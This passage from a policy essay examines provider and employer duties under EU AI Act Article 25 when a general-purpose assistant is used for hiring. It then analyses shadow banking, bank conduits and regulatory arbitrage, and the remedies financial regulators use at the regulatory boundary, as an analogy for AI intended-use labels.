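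- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

These additions would help an employer whose supplier offered only a product brochure. The first may help less than it seems, because the provider of an assistant outside the high-risk class may have no such documentation and could argue that the duty covers only documents it already has.

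The same paragraph contains an exception for an original provider that has "clearly specified" that its system must not become high-risk. In the original version, which the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, such a provider had no obligation "to hand over the documentation", so a new provider could argue that it was still entitled to technical access and other help. The omnibus made the duty more specific, but it also ruled out that argument by releasing the original provider from the obligation "to cooperate with the new providers and hand over the documentation".

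The exception is oddly drafted. It provides that "this paragraph" does not apply, but the paragraph's first sentence is what ends the original provider's status. Under a literal reading, a clear exclusion would leave the original provider as a provider of the high-risk system alongside the employer. Lawmakers can hardly have wanted an exclusion to increase a company's responsibility, and the end of the exception mentions only cooperation and documentation. A court would therefore probably limit the exception to those duties, but the Commission could settle the point in its guidance.

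It is also unclear what counts as a clear specification. CERRE asks the Commission to explain where a provider must state the restriction, in what form, and whether technical safeguards must support it. A usage policy that bans "hiring decisions" might be enough, or the provider might have to state that nobody may turn the assistant into a high-risk system.

### How an exclusion can leave the employer without help

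If a provider's documents all exclude hiring, its assistant probably stays out of the high-risk class even though it can still rank CVs. If an employer then adopts the assistant for hiring, the same exclusion probably also releases the provider from the duty to help. The employer has all the duties of a provider but no right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs to fulfil them. The applicants' position is unchanged, and the original provider still receives the employer's subscription payments.

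There is a reasonable case for the exception. A company that has told its customers not to use its assistant for hiring should not have to give documents and testing access to a customer that does so anyway. Otherwise, customers could break the terms to obtain information that the company would not normally share, although Article 25(5) already protects trade secrets and confidential business information. The exception could also discourage the forbidden use, since an employer that cannot demonstrate compliance has a reason to choose a product sold for recruitment. This deterrent works only if the employer knows that it has become a provider.

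The text of Article 25(2) does not require the original provider to enforce its exclusion of high-risk uses. The Council's 2022 clause on general-purpose systems would have required providers to act against misuse once they learned of it. Under the current exception, a provider could notice that customers regularly use its system to rank applicants, do nothing, and still argue that it had clearly specified the system's limits.

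The employer might also get help through Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and assistance needed for compliance. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that officials in the European Parliament provisionally agreed in March 2026 to extend cooperation duties to the providers of general-purpose models. The final text of Article 25(4) includes AI models among the things a third party may supply.

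Unlike Article 25(2), this provision has no exception for suppliers that have excluded high-risk use, so CERRE considers it unclear whether they might still have to cooperate. Schnurr proposes that the duty arise only if the supplier has a direct contract with the high-risk provider concerning the high-risk system, and that suppliers be able to exclude such use in their terms. But he would disregard the exclusion if the supplier had a contract concerning that system and had marketed its product for high-risk uses, or had known of the use and accepted it.

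This proposal would prevent a supplier from selling an assistant to a recruitment company for ranking CVs while disclaiming that use in the small print. It would not help the employer in the running example, whose contract is for a general office assistant. Schnurr sets this limit so that suppliers do not have high-risk duties for uses they neither expect nor know about. That reason is much weaker when a supplier has seen the use in its own records.

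### Whether the user alone should be responsible

BSA argues that the party that changes a system's purpose should be solely responsible for the resulting high-risk system. It says authorities and users are better served by one identifiable provider than by also holding the original provider liable for a change it neither made nor controlled. BSA has a good point about the choice of use, since the employer decides whether to use the assistant for hiring, how much weight to give its ranking and whether a recruiter reads the other 195 applications.

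Gardhouse and colleagues think that responsibility for reducing risk usually has to be shared among companies. They observe that developers of general-purpose models usually have more expertise and resources, while the companies that build products on the models or use them know more about the setting. Developers cannot foresee every risk in a particular workplace, so some risks have to be managed during use. Other risks are easier to control in the model itself. For example, preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable than asking every company that builds an agent to filter it out.

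They also cite American experience with software vendors that shifted risk management to their customers, a shift that can make risk management less effective when customers lack practical control. This criticism applies to the exception in Article 25(2), which can leave the employer responsible for a model it cannot examine. It applies less to the transfer of duties itself, since the employer controls its hiring procedure. BSA's word "solely" also goes further than Article 25, because an original provider that has not excluded high-risk use must still help.

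The omnibus divides responsibility differently in its ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. According to the Future of Life Institute copy, a provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to produce such material. A provider also breaks it if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and its design or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification. The safeguards must take account of foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that comes to light. A deployer breaks the ban only by using the system to produce such material.

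Under this arrangement, the provider is responsible for safeguards and the user for the choice of use, and neither can avoid responsibility through a label alone. The arrangement would be harder to apply to hiring, because ranking CVs is lawful and difficult to filter. But the same regulation that widened the exception in Article 25(2) shows that lawmakers can hold a provider responsible for foreseeable misuse without making it responsible for everything its customers do.

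### Who would notice the change of purpose

As CERRE notes, the Act does not appear to require a company that changes a system's purpose to tell the original provider. It is also unclear whether the provider must monitor its customers for such changes. Monitoring could be difficult or impossible for a provider with many customers who connect their own software to its system, and even a provider with few customers may see little of how they use the system.

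These limits vary between products. Anthropic estimated how often educators used Claude to assess students, so the provider of a chat assistant can find at least some listed uses in its own records. The provider would not always know who was asking or what they did with the answer. Closer monitoring would mean analysing more of what customers write, including the personal details in applicants' CVs.

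Authorities have few records to start from. The provider of a high-risk system must register it in an EU database, but an employer that does not realise it has become a provider will not do so. Article 80 sets out a procedure for systems wrongly classified as not high-risk. CERRE discusses this procedure for providers that rely on the Article 6(3) filter, and authorities can ask these providers for their written assessment. An employer that pastes CVs into an assistant has probably not written one, so an authority would need the employer's chat records, its hiring instructions or evidence from its staff.

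Rejected applicants are unlikely to alert the authority. Deployers of high-risk systems must tell people when AI is used in decisions about them, according to Data Protection Report, but an employer that thinks it is using an ordinary office assistant may not know this duty applies. If an applicant does complain, the evidence may be split between the employer, which a national authority supervises, and the assistant's provider, which the AI Office may supervise. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this division of powers could delay action against risks from agents.

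Personal accounts make detection even harder. If the employee ranks the applicants with her own consumer account, the provider may see only an individual user, and the employer may have no contract with the provider and no access to the conversation. She is working, so the exception for personal, non-professional use should not apply. If her employer has forbidden her to use the assistant, it is less clear whether she is using it under the employer's authority.

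A parent who asks an assistant to compare ten babysitters is not a deployer if this is a personal, non-professional activity. But Article 25(1) also covers any "other third-party", which could in theory include private individuals. It would be absurd to expect a parent to run a quality management system, so the Commission should rule this reading out.

*Article 96*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25. In its May draft on high-risk classification, the Commission restates the three ways of becoming a provider and promises more detail in separate guidelines. It does not appear to have published these yet.

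## Shadow banking and the boundary problem

Financial firms learned to do business just outside the reach of regulation long before anyone wrote rules for AI. Economists have measured the results in money, including who gained and who eventually paid. In one of the best-documented cases, large banks used a type of investment vehicle before the financial crisis of 2007–2009 to finance loans with little or none of the capital that ordinary lending required.

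### What a bank does and why governments regulate it

A bank borrows for short periods and lends for long ones. Its depositors can withdraw their money at any time, but a company that has borrowed to build a factory may need ten years to repay. This suits both depositors and borrowers as long as only a few depositors want their money on the same day. In a bank run, many depositors become nervous and withdraw at once. The bank then has to sell loans quickly at low prices, so even a sound bank can fail because people expect it to.

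Many governments insure deposits so that savers have no reason to rush to withdraw their money, but insured savers also have little reason to ask what the bank does with it. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) sets out the economic case for regulation. A bank earns the profits from risky lending in good years, but other banks and the wider economy bear part of the losses in a crisis. The bank therefore has an incentive to borrow more than is good for the economy, and the prospect of government support strengthens that incentive.

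Regulators respond mainly with capital requirements. Capital is money from the bank's owners, which the bank does not have to repay. If a bank funds $100 million of loans with $8 million from shareholders and $92 million from depositors, it can lose $8 million before its depositors lose anything. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) records an agreement among the central banks of the Group of Ten, a club of large economies, to apply common minimum standards. Under the resulting rules, a bank needed capital of roughly 8% of its risk-weighted assets, with ordinary corporate loans counted in full and safer assets counted for less. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors, so the requirement makes lending more expensive for the bank.

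A company can do a bank's work without being a bank. A *conduit* is a company that a bank or other sponsor sets up solely to buy and hold loans or securities, typically ones that mature in three to five years. It pays for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt secured on those assets and usually due within 30 days. When the paper falls due, the conduit repays it by selling new paper. Most buyers are money market funds, which invest their customers' cash in safe short-term debt and can leave by not buying again. A conduit borrows short and lends long, so it can suffer a run even though it has no depositors. Acharya and colleagues call this kind of finance *shadow banking*, because it performs the functions of banks with less regulation and off their balance sheets.

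### Goodhart's boundary problem

During the crisis, the economist Charles Goodhart offered a general explanation of why business moves to such places in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008). *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (2009), a report he wrote with several co-authors, gives a fuller version. The argument has five steps.

1. **Effective rules are costly.** A rule that works stops firms from doing something they would have chosen to do, and this often lowers their return on capital.
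2. **Substitutes outside become more attractive.** Firms just beyond the regulatory perimeter do not bear the cost, so they can offer savers, borrowers or shareholders better terms.
3. **Customers and capital move out.** Regulated firms try to keep the business by opening connected operations outside. The banks' conduits were an example.
4. **In a panic, money rushes back.** Official protection is strongest inside the perimeter, so frightened creditors withdraw from unprotected firms and move their funds to protected ones.
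5. **The rush deepens the crisis.** Unregulated firms have to sell assets quickly to repay their creditors.

Goodhart and his co-authors conclude that such a boundary almost guarantees outward flows in good years and sudden reversals in bad ones. This can happen even when everyone acts honestly and the rule is well written. The problem is greatest for rules that work, and the 2009 report even suggests that a rule may be ineffective if nobody is trying to avoid it. Goodhart accepted that his own proposal to raise capital requirements during booms would have the same problem.

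The report illustrates the argument with "narrow banking", a recurring proposal to limit deposit insurance to banks that hold only safe, liquid assets. Such a bank earns little, so it cannot pay competitive interest or offer services such as overdrafts. In normal times most customers would prefer the broader, uninsured banks, which would grow faster and provide most of the credit. Once enough voters had money there, they would demand protection too, and the government would find it hard to refuse. In the nineteenth century, Britain's Post Office Savings Bank and Trustee Savings Bank were close to narrow banks, but nobody seriously considered restricting the safety net to them.

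Some of the steps have exceptions. Regulation can raise profits if it gives customers more confidence in a product or keeps competitors out. How much business moves depends on how easily customers can switch. A saver who can replace a bank deposit with an almost identical product will respond to a small difference in interest, but one who would have to lock up the money for years may not.

Some outward flows do no harm from a regulator's point of view. When foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a huge office development in London, British regulators were relieved that British banks had not. But an earlier property boom had ended much as one would expect from Goodhart's argument. In the early 1970s "fringe banks", which operated outside the main controls, borrowed in wholesale markets to provide much of Britain's property finance. They collapsed with the property market in late 1973, and the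 Bank of England organised a rescue of the better ones. According to the 2009 report, however, the constraints that had sent property lending to the fringe were only partly regulatory.

### Moving $100 million off the balance sheet

Suppose an American bank sells $100 million of corporate loans to a conduit, which pays for them by issuing commercial paper. The buyers of the paper want assurance that they will be repaid, so the bank provides a *liquidity line*, a promise lasting a year or less to lend to the conduit or buy its assets if the conduit cannot sell new paper.

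How much capital the bank needed depended on what regulators thought the promise covered. A credit guarantee obliges the bank to pay whatever happens to the loans, so regulators treated it like owning them. They assumed that a liquidity line covered only problems of timing, so a short-term line required no capital. From 30 September 2004, *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), a joint rule by four American regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS), counted 10% of a short-term line as if it were a loan.

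| Arrangement | Calculation | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Bank keeps the loans | $100m × 8% | $8m |
| Conduit with a short-term line, before the change | $100m × 0% × 8% | $0 |
| Conduit with a short-term line, after the change | $100m × 10% × 8% | $0.8m |
| The same, plus a credit guarantee for 10% of the loans | ($10m + $90m × 10%) × 8% | $1.52m |

Even after the reform, a bank that used only a liquidity line needed a tenth of the capital that the same loans would have required on its own books. The last row is closer to normal practice, because conduits typically also had a credit guarantee for 5–10% of their assets.

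The agencies recognised that even a short liquidity line exposed a bank to credit risk, and they first proposed to count 20% of it. In seven of the 13 letters they received, commenters objected that this was too high, given how little banks had lost on such lines. One commenter warned that the charge would put American banks at a disadvantage to foreign banks and non-bank lenders, so the risk of losing business to lenders outside the rule became an argument for weakening it. The agencies generally agreed with the critics and settled on 10%.

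In practice, a liquidity line covered nearly as much as a credit guarantee. The bank could refuse to pay only if the conduit's assets were in default, and the contracts usually defined default by slow-moving measures such as credit ratings or the share of late payments. The 2004 rule allowed a line to fund assets until they were 90 days overdue, while the median maturity of outstanding paper was 28 days. Investors who heard bad news could therefore withdraw their money well before the bank's promise lapsed.

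A change in accounting standards briefly threatened the arrangement. The energy company Enron had hidden debt in similar vehicles before it collapsed in 2001, and American standard-setters responded by requiring many banks to put their conduits on their balance sheets. The agencies then let banks exclude these assets when calculating risk-weighted capital, temporarily at first and permanently in the 2004 rule.

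That left the leverage ratio, a simpler test that compares a bank's capital with its total assets. Most large American banks removed their conduits from this calculation by selling "expected loss notes", whose buyers took on the small loss that past default rates predicted. Acharya and colleagues cite an estimate that these notes amounted to only 0.1% of conduit assets. At that rate, a bank could take the $100 million pool off its balance sheet by selling notes worth about $100,000, while keeping the risk of any large loss.

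Acharya and colleagues also estimate what conduits were worth to banks. They assume that capital costs five percentage points more per year than short-term debt, so the $8 million in the example would cost $400,000 a year. Judging by the few figures banks published, a conduit of this size earned about $100,000 a year. With full capital, the bank would have lost $300,000 a year. With the $0.8 million required after 2004 for the line alone, it would have made about $60,000.

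The result depends heavily on the type of asset. Many conduits held securities rated AAA, the top credit rating, which banks could count at only 20% of their value under the American rules. A bank holding $100 million of them directly would have needed $1.6 million of capital, at a cost of $80,000 a year, and would still have made a small profit. On these figures, banks had a strong motive to avoid capital requirements on ordinary loans and a much weaker one on top-rated securities.

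### Who bore the losses in 2007 and 2008

If banks used conduits to pass risk to investors, investors should have borne the losses when the assets fell in value, but if banks used them to avoid capital requirements while keeping the risk, the banks should have borne the losses. Acharya and colleagues tested this with Moody's reports on 938 conduits between 2001 and 2009, which covered practically the whole market. They also used records of 777,758 commercial paper sales and the accounts of 126 large American and European banks. In January 2007 there were 301 conduits with $1.24 trillion of paper outstanding. Conduits sponsored by commercial banks had issued 74% of this paper, and liquidity guarantees covered 61%.

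The researchers first asked whether banks short of capital used conduits more. They followed the same banks from 2000 to 2006 and adjusted for size, profitability and sources of funding. When a bank's ratio of equity to total assets rose by one standard deviation, its liquidity-backed paper fell by about 10 percentage points of equity, compared with an average of 25%. Conduits with credit guarantees, which saved no capital, showed no such pattern. The comparison matters because a bank that only wanted more investments could have used either kind of guarantee.

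The link with the official capital ratio, which uses risk-weighted assets, was not statistically significant. Acharya and colleagues had expected a weak link, because conduits helped banks keep that ratio up. This is plausible, but their case then depends on the simpler ratio being the better sign that a bank is short of capital.

Banks' use of conduits varied with capital and accounting rules, both between countries and over time. Spain and Portugal required as much capital for assets in conduits as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. In the United States, the conduit market stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and started growing again after the agencies' decision in 2004. Commercial banks' liquidity-backed paper rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007.

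The run began on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that had invested in mortgage securities. Within a day, the premium over the federal funds rate that conduits paid to borrow overnight jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. The total amount of paper fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. Investors' outcomes depended on the guarantee.

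| Guarantee | Paper outstanding, July 2007 | Share in default by the end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit guarantee | $204bn | 0% |
| Liquidity guarantee | $844bn | 0% |
| Extendible notes, which the conduit could repay late | $243bn | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicles, which also had unguaranteed debt | $104bn | 16.6% |

Investors in 97.5% of the commercial paper got all their money back. There are no public data on how much the underlying assets lost, so Acharya and colleagues assumed loss rates of 5% and 15%. On those assumptions, sponsors lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, and outside investors between about $2 billion and $5 billion. The totals are only illustrative, but the division between sponsors and investors follows from the record of defaults.

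The guarantees could ruin a small bank. Sachsen Landesbank in Germany sponsored $12.5 billion of commercial paper but had only $1.3 billion of core capital. It could not honour its guarantees and needed a rescue eight days after the run began. Large banks could absorb the losses but went into the rest of the crisis weaker.

Investors fled the conduits, as Goodhart's argument predicts, but the guarantees left the regulated banks with the losses. In a 2012 version of the study, Acharya and colleagues called regulatory arbitrage "the main motive" for setting up conduits. They changed this to "an important motive" in the published 2013 article, which fits the evidence better, since the study shows that capital rules mattered but not that they mattered most.

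### How much of finance lies outside the perimeter

In *A Macroprudential Perspective on the Regulatory Boundaries of U.S. Financial Assets*, Federal Reserve economists Arseneau, Brang and colleagues (2022) measured the boundary for the whole financial system, not only for conduits, using the national financial accounts from 1980 to 2020. They sorted each type of institution by whether it had a prudential regulator, meaning one responsible for its financial soundness. They counted banks, insurers and mutual funds as regulated, and finance companies, which make much the same loans as banks but do not take insured deposits, as unregulated.

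Unregulated institutions held about 35% of financial assets until the late 1990s and about 25% by 2020. The financial system more than doubled relative to the economy between 1980 and 2008, but most of that growth was in regulated institutions. Financial activity therefore did not move steadily to the unregulated sector over these four decades.

The pattern within credit cycles is closer to Goodhart's account. Arseneau and colleagues removed the long-term trends and compared the unregulated share with the amount of credit in the economy. In the first twenty years, the unregulated share tended to fall when credit boomed (a correlation of −0.67). In the last twenty, it tended to rise (a correlation of 0.40), and unregulated institutions played a larger part in the boom that ended in 2008. The economists make no claim about the cause of either pattern.

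The measure omits hedge funds and private equity firms because the accounts do not list them separately, and including them would raise the unregulated share. It also counts pension funds as unregulated, although they have no depositors who could run.

Business can also leave the strictest rules while remaining regulated, a shift that a simple division into regulated and unregulated misses. Banks' share of regulated assets fell from about two-thirds in the early 1980s to about one-third by the early 2000s, while the share of mutual funds, money market funds and securities dealers grew. Securities regulators oversee these firms and focus more on markets than on the soundness of each institution.

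At the end of 2024, non-banks held $256.8 trillion, or 51.0% of the world's financial assets, and banks held 38.0%. Non-bank assets grew by 9.4% that year, twice the rate for banks. These are the newest worldwide figures, from the *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities.

That 51% is too broad a measure of shadow banking because it includes pension funds, insurers and funds that own shares. The Board's narrow measure, which covers non-banks whose lending and credit activities may carry bank-like risks, came to $76.3 trillion, or 15.4% of financial assets. About three-quarters of it was in investment funds that could suffer runs, such as money market and bond funds. Securitisation vehicles, the category closest to the old conduits, held $5.3 trillion. The narrow measure does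 not account for existing safeguards, so it may overstate the danger.

### Regulatory arbitrage and other causes of growth

*Regulatory arbitrage* means changing the form of an activity to escape a rule while keeping its economic substance. A conduit with a liquidity line fits this description well. The loans moved to another company and the capital requirement almost disappeared, but the bank still stood to lose money if borrowers defaulted. Growth outside the banking system is much weaker evidence of arbitrage because it has several other causes.

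One is rising prices. According to the Financial Stability Board, higher share prices accounted for more than 85% of the growth in equity funds' assets in 2024. In bond funds, more than 85% of the growth came from new money. Investors may buy bond funds for many reasons, most of them unrelated to bank capital rules.

Demand for safe short-term assets is a more serious rival explanation for the conduits. Money market funds had large sums to invest, and the law restricted them to highly rated debt. By July 2007 asset-backed commercial paper had become the largest instrument in the American money market, ahead of Treasury bills. Without the funds as buyers, conduits could not have grown so large, whatever the capital rules.

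But demand alone does not explain which guarantees the banks chose. During the run, paper with credit guarantees held up about as well as paper with liquidity guarantees, which suggests that investors considered the two equally safe. Banks could have met the demand with either, and they mostly chose the kind that required less capital. Demand also does not explain why Spanish and Portuguese banks stayed out of the market. Most likely, investors' demand made conduits possible, and the capital rules gave banks a reason to sponsor them and largely determined the form of the guarantee.

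Much non-bank finance is also useful and does not evade regulation. Even conduits often had an ordinary commercial purpose, such as giving companies cash for invoices their customers had not yet paid. A pension fund that buys a 20-year bond to pay pensions in 20 years does not need a bank's capital rules, because nobody can demand the money tomorrow. The 2009 report similarly describes the aim of regulation as stopping key institutions from overstretching themselves, rather than stopping every other firm from doing business it considers profitable.

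Private credit (loans that non-bank lenders negotiate directly with companies) is harder to judge. Many private credit funds borrow little and do not let investors withdraw on demand, so the Board leaves most of the sector out of its narrow measure. Some of these loans may have left the banks because of capital requirements. But if the fund's investors really bear the losses and cannot suddenly withdraw their money, moving the loans out of banks has changed the substance of the lending as well as its form, and may have made the financial system safer.

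That depends on who ultimately provides the money. The Board warns of fragile borrowers, out-of-date valuations, possible hidden layers of debt and growing links with other institutions. If a bank lends to the fund, some of the risk may return to the bank, as it did with the conduits. Authorities do not yet have the data to check this properly. They could identify only about $0.5 trillion of private credit, partly because some countries supplied no figures, while commercial estimates of the market range from $1.5 trillion to $2.0 trillion.

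## How financial regulators redraw the boundary and what carries over to AI

When business grows just outside the rules, financial regulators have four main remedies. They can apply existing rules based on what a transaction does, whatever its contract calls it. They can charge regulated firms for their links to unregulated ones, bring the most important unregulated firms under supervision, or apply the same rules to an activity whoever performs it. Lawmakers who worry about intended-use labels on AI could try a version of each, but some would be much weaker than in finance.

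### Reading rules by economic function

Before the crisis, a European bank's short-term liquidity line to a conduit had a risk weight of zero, so the bank held no capital against it. The EU directive reserved this treatment for facilities of less than a year, so banks kept the lines shorter than that and routinely renewed them. Tröger (2014), in *How Special Are They?*, argues that supervisors accepted this because they read the directive almost literally. The conduits could not have operated without the renewals, so the banks carried the full credit risk. In Tröger's view, the capital rules, read in light of their purpose, already required capital against that risk, and supervisors could have insisted on it without a new law.

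He proposes a general method in which a supervisor who meets an unfamiliar transaction looks for a traditional equivalent and asks how the existing rules would treat it. The firm must then prove that its version makes the supply of credit more efficient and does not merely avoid a rule. The supervisor does not need to know exactly how risky the transaction is, and can use the method to extend a rule but not to relax one.

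Tröger gives the example of American money market funds, which lent cash to banks through repos. In a repo, the borrower hands over securities and promises to buy them back. After the crisis, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) classed repos of more than seven days as illiquid and limited illiquid investments to 5% of a fund's assets. Banks then set up separate companies that sold commercial paper to the funds and lent the proceeds to the banks' own securities dealers through repos. The funds could buy this paper without limit, although repayment still depended on the value of the collateral. A supervisor using Tröger's method would probably have counted the paper as a repo.

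Critics of judgement-based supervision say that it needs highly skilled staff and leaves firms unsure of the law. Tröger answers that constantly rewriting detailed rules also takes skilled staff, and that a firm knows whether it chose a structure to avoid a rule. His second answer assumes that a structure has a single motive, but conduits both saved capital and met a real demand for safe short-term debt. In such mixed cases, the outcome would depend mostly on who has to prove what. Tröger also concedes that his method may not reach most of shadow banking, because some non-bank lending is simply more efficient.

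His method is a proposal, but American courts have long applied a functional test to investments. In *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1946) considered a Florida company that sold narrow strips of citrus grove. Most buyers lived in other states and lacked the knowledge and equipment to grow fruit. A sister company offered them ten-year contracts to tend the trees, pool and sell the fruit, and pay each owner a share of the profit. These contracts covered 85% of the acreage sold in the three years to May 1943. The company had not registered its offers with the SEC, and the lower courts treated each deal as a land sale with a separate management agreement.

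The Supreme Court read the documents together and found an "investment contract", which is a kind of security. Under its test, a contract qualifies if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits solely from the efforts of others, "regardless of the legal terminology in which such contracts are clothed". The company therefore had to register its offers, even if it had honestly misunderstood the law. Justice Frankfurter dissented, arguing that the possibility of other sellers using similar contracts to evade the law did not make Howey's contracts evasive. In a later brief, the U.S. Department of Justice quoted the Court's statement in another case that Congress meant to regulate investments "by whatever name they are called".

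*Howey* remains the test for sales of crypto assets. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, an SEC interpretation of March 2026 applies the test without replacing it. Chapman and Cutler's *No Longer the Securities and Everything Commission* (2026) explains that the issuer's promises, not the token's technology, determine whether a token sale is an investment contract. Another firm, Davis Polk, adds that it is still unclear when and for how long a token that is not itself a security remains subject to such a contract. Under the test, the name on the contract does not matter but what the seller leads buyers to expect matters greatly, so the same token can fall inside or outside securities law depending on how its issuer sells it.

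### Charging banks for their links to outsiders

Most conduits could not sell their paper without a bank's promise, so regulators could reach them by making that promise more expensive. In 2009, as Tröger explains, American accounting standard-setters required a sponsor to include a vehicle in its own accounts if the sponsor controlled the activities that mattered most to the vehicle's performance and was exposed to significant losses or entitled to significant benefits. International standard-setters adopted a similar test.

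In the earlier example of $100 million of corporate loans, a bank with only a short-term liquidity line needed $0.8 million of capital after the 2004 reform. If the bank has to include the conduit in its accounts and its capital calculation, the requirement returns to $8 million. A regulator can also count more of the line as a loan, and at 50% the bank would need $4 million.

In *Shadow Banking*, Ramos Muñoz (2016) calls such measures indirect regulation because they act on the bank rather than the outside entity. The international programme after the crisis also included limits on large exposures and capital requirements for banks' investments in funds. A related reform required securitisation sponsors to keep 5% of the exposure, so that they would lose money if they packaged bad loans.

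The accounting change made avoidance harder, but sponsors could still look for structures just outside the new definition. Tröger reports that some sold the first slice of a conduit's losses to a third party to avoid meeting the new consolidation test, an arrangement that closely resembles the expected loss notes banks had used before the crisis.

Regulators and academics also emphasise different effects of strict bank rules. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Barr*, reports that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr argued in June 2026 that strong bank regulation limits risks at non-banks, and warned that lower capital requirements could produce a credit "sugar high". Schwarcz (2012), in *Regulating Shadow Banking*, expects that stricter bank rules will almost certainly increase demand for shadow banking. Both can be right, because a charge on a bank's promise restrains non-banks that depend on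 the promise but sends customers to those that can do without it.

### Designating important non-banks

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the crisis, created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. FSOC can place a non-bank under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress, or the nature of its business, could threaten the country's financial stability. To be eligible, a company must earn at least 85% of its revenue from financial activities or have at least 85% of its assets in them. FSOC must consider ten listed factors, including the company's debts, its off-balance-sheet exposures, its reliance on short-term funding and how closely other agencies already regulate it. A designated company must meet requirements on capital, liquidity and risk management, and plan for its own failure.

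*MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, a 2016 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, shows how difficult this power is to use. In July 2013, FSOC told MetLife, a large insurer, that it was considering the company for designation. FSOC staff met company representatives 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages of material. FSOC voted 9–1 for designation in December 2014, before the Federal Reserve had set any standards for designated insurers.

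Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the decision because FSOC had departed from its own 2012 guidance without admitting it and had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The guidance had made a company's vulnerability to distress part of the assessment, and had defined a threat to stability as one severe enough to inflict significant damage on the wider economy. FSOC abandoned both positions in MetLife's case. The judge accepted that MetLife was eligible for designation, so FSOC had the legal power to move the boundary but lost because of how it had used that power.

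The government has since changed the test repeatedly. FSOC's 2019 guidance put risky activities first and left the designation of companies as a fallback, and its 2023 guidance reversed much of this. In March 2026 FSOC voted unanimously to propose a return to the 2019 approach. Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2026), it would

- designate a company only if action on the activity could not, or did not, deal with the risk
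- estimate how likely the company is to fall into distress
- proceed only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs
- require a threat of "severe damage" to the economy, a higher threshold than in 2023.

The second and third points would write the court's main objections into FSOC's procedure. The U.S. Treasury presented the proposal as a way to focus first on risks from specific activities. Americans for Financial Reform's *FSOC’s Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations Undermines its Ability* (2026) warns that the proposal would erode FSOC's authority over insurers, mortgage lenders and private credit firms.

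At FSOC's meeting on 15 July, members heard about the public comments but had yet to finalise the guidance, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of the next quarterly review, mentions no vote to adopt it. The change may matter little in practice for now. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes that FSOC has designated no company in more than a decade and that the last designated companies lost that status during the first Trump administration.

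### The same rules for the same activity

Designation depends on picking the right companies, whereas an activity-based rule applies to anyone who does the regulated activity. In *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the economist Gustavo Pessoa argues for adding activity-based rules to the existing system. An investment fund that lets investors withdraw quickly but holds assets it cannot sell quickly may have to dump them in a panic, much as a bank would. Pessoa wants regulators to see similar risk-creating activities in whatever legal form they occur, and to have the authority to monitor those with bank-like effects, without regulating every fund like a bank.

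Carstens, Claessens and colleagues, in *Regulating big techs in finance*, describe the current rules for financial services as activity-based, so a large technology company that enters payments or lending meets the rules for that activity. But it can also use data from its shops and social networks to grow very quickly. In their account, this creates new problems with market power and the control of data, which come from the company's combination of businesses. A regulator who looks only at the payment service will not see these problems.

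*Fintech regulation* (2021), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, disputes the slogan "same activity, same regulation". It argues that regulators have little room to harmonise the rules further without harming more important policy goals, and that there is a strong case for relying more on entity-based rules, which apply to a company as a whole. For large technology companies, these rules would cover areas such as competition and operational resilience.

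Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) add in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* that rules against systemic risk need not treat competitors equally, whether the rules apply to entities or to activities. The risk depends on how a lender funds itself as well as on the loan. If a bank and a pension fund made the same loan, for example, only the bank could suffer a run, so identical capital rules would either burden the fund unnecessarily or leave the bank with too little protection.

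### What AI labels share with shadow banking

These writers on finance did not discuss intended-use labels, so the comparison that follows is an inference from their work and the AI Act.

Staying outside the regulatory boundary greatly reduces costs in both fields. The bank in the example avoided most of its $8 million capital requirement by moving loans to a conduit, and an AI provider avoids most of its potential duties by staying below the high-risk threshold. But a capital requirement grows with every loan, whereas a provider does much of the work required for high-risk systems, such as documentation and testing, once for each purpose, however many customers it has. The difference in cost may therefore matter most to small providers, who have fewer customers to spread the cost over.

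In both fields, the regulated party also controls the form that the rule depends on. Without being dishonest, banks could choose the kind of guarantee that required less capital, and an AI provider can choose how to describe an assistant without changing its abilities.

Activity outside the regulatory boundary also depends on a few large firms. Conduits relied on their sponsoring banks, and many AI products rely on models from a handful of developers. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) warns that operational failures could disrupt many financial institutions at once if they use the same cloud providers, model vendors or data pipelines. This concentration also helps regulators, who can affect thousands of users by changing the rules for a few suppliers. However, a supplier that others depend on may not have kept the risk. A sponsoring bank lost its own money when a conduit's assets failed,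 but an AI assistant's provider may lose nothing when an employer using it rejects a good applicant.

### Where the comparison breaks down

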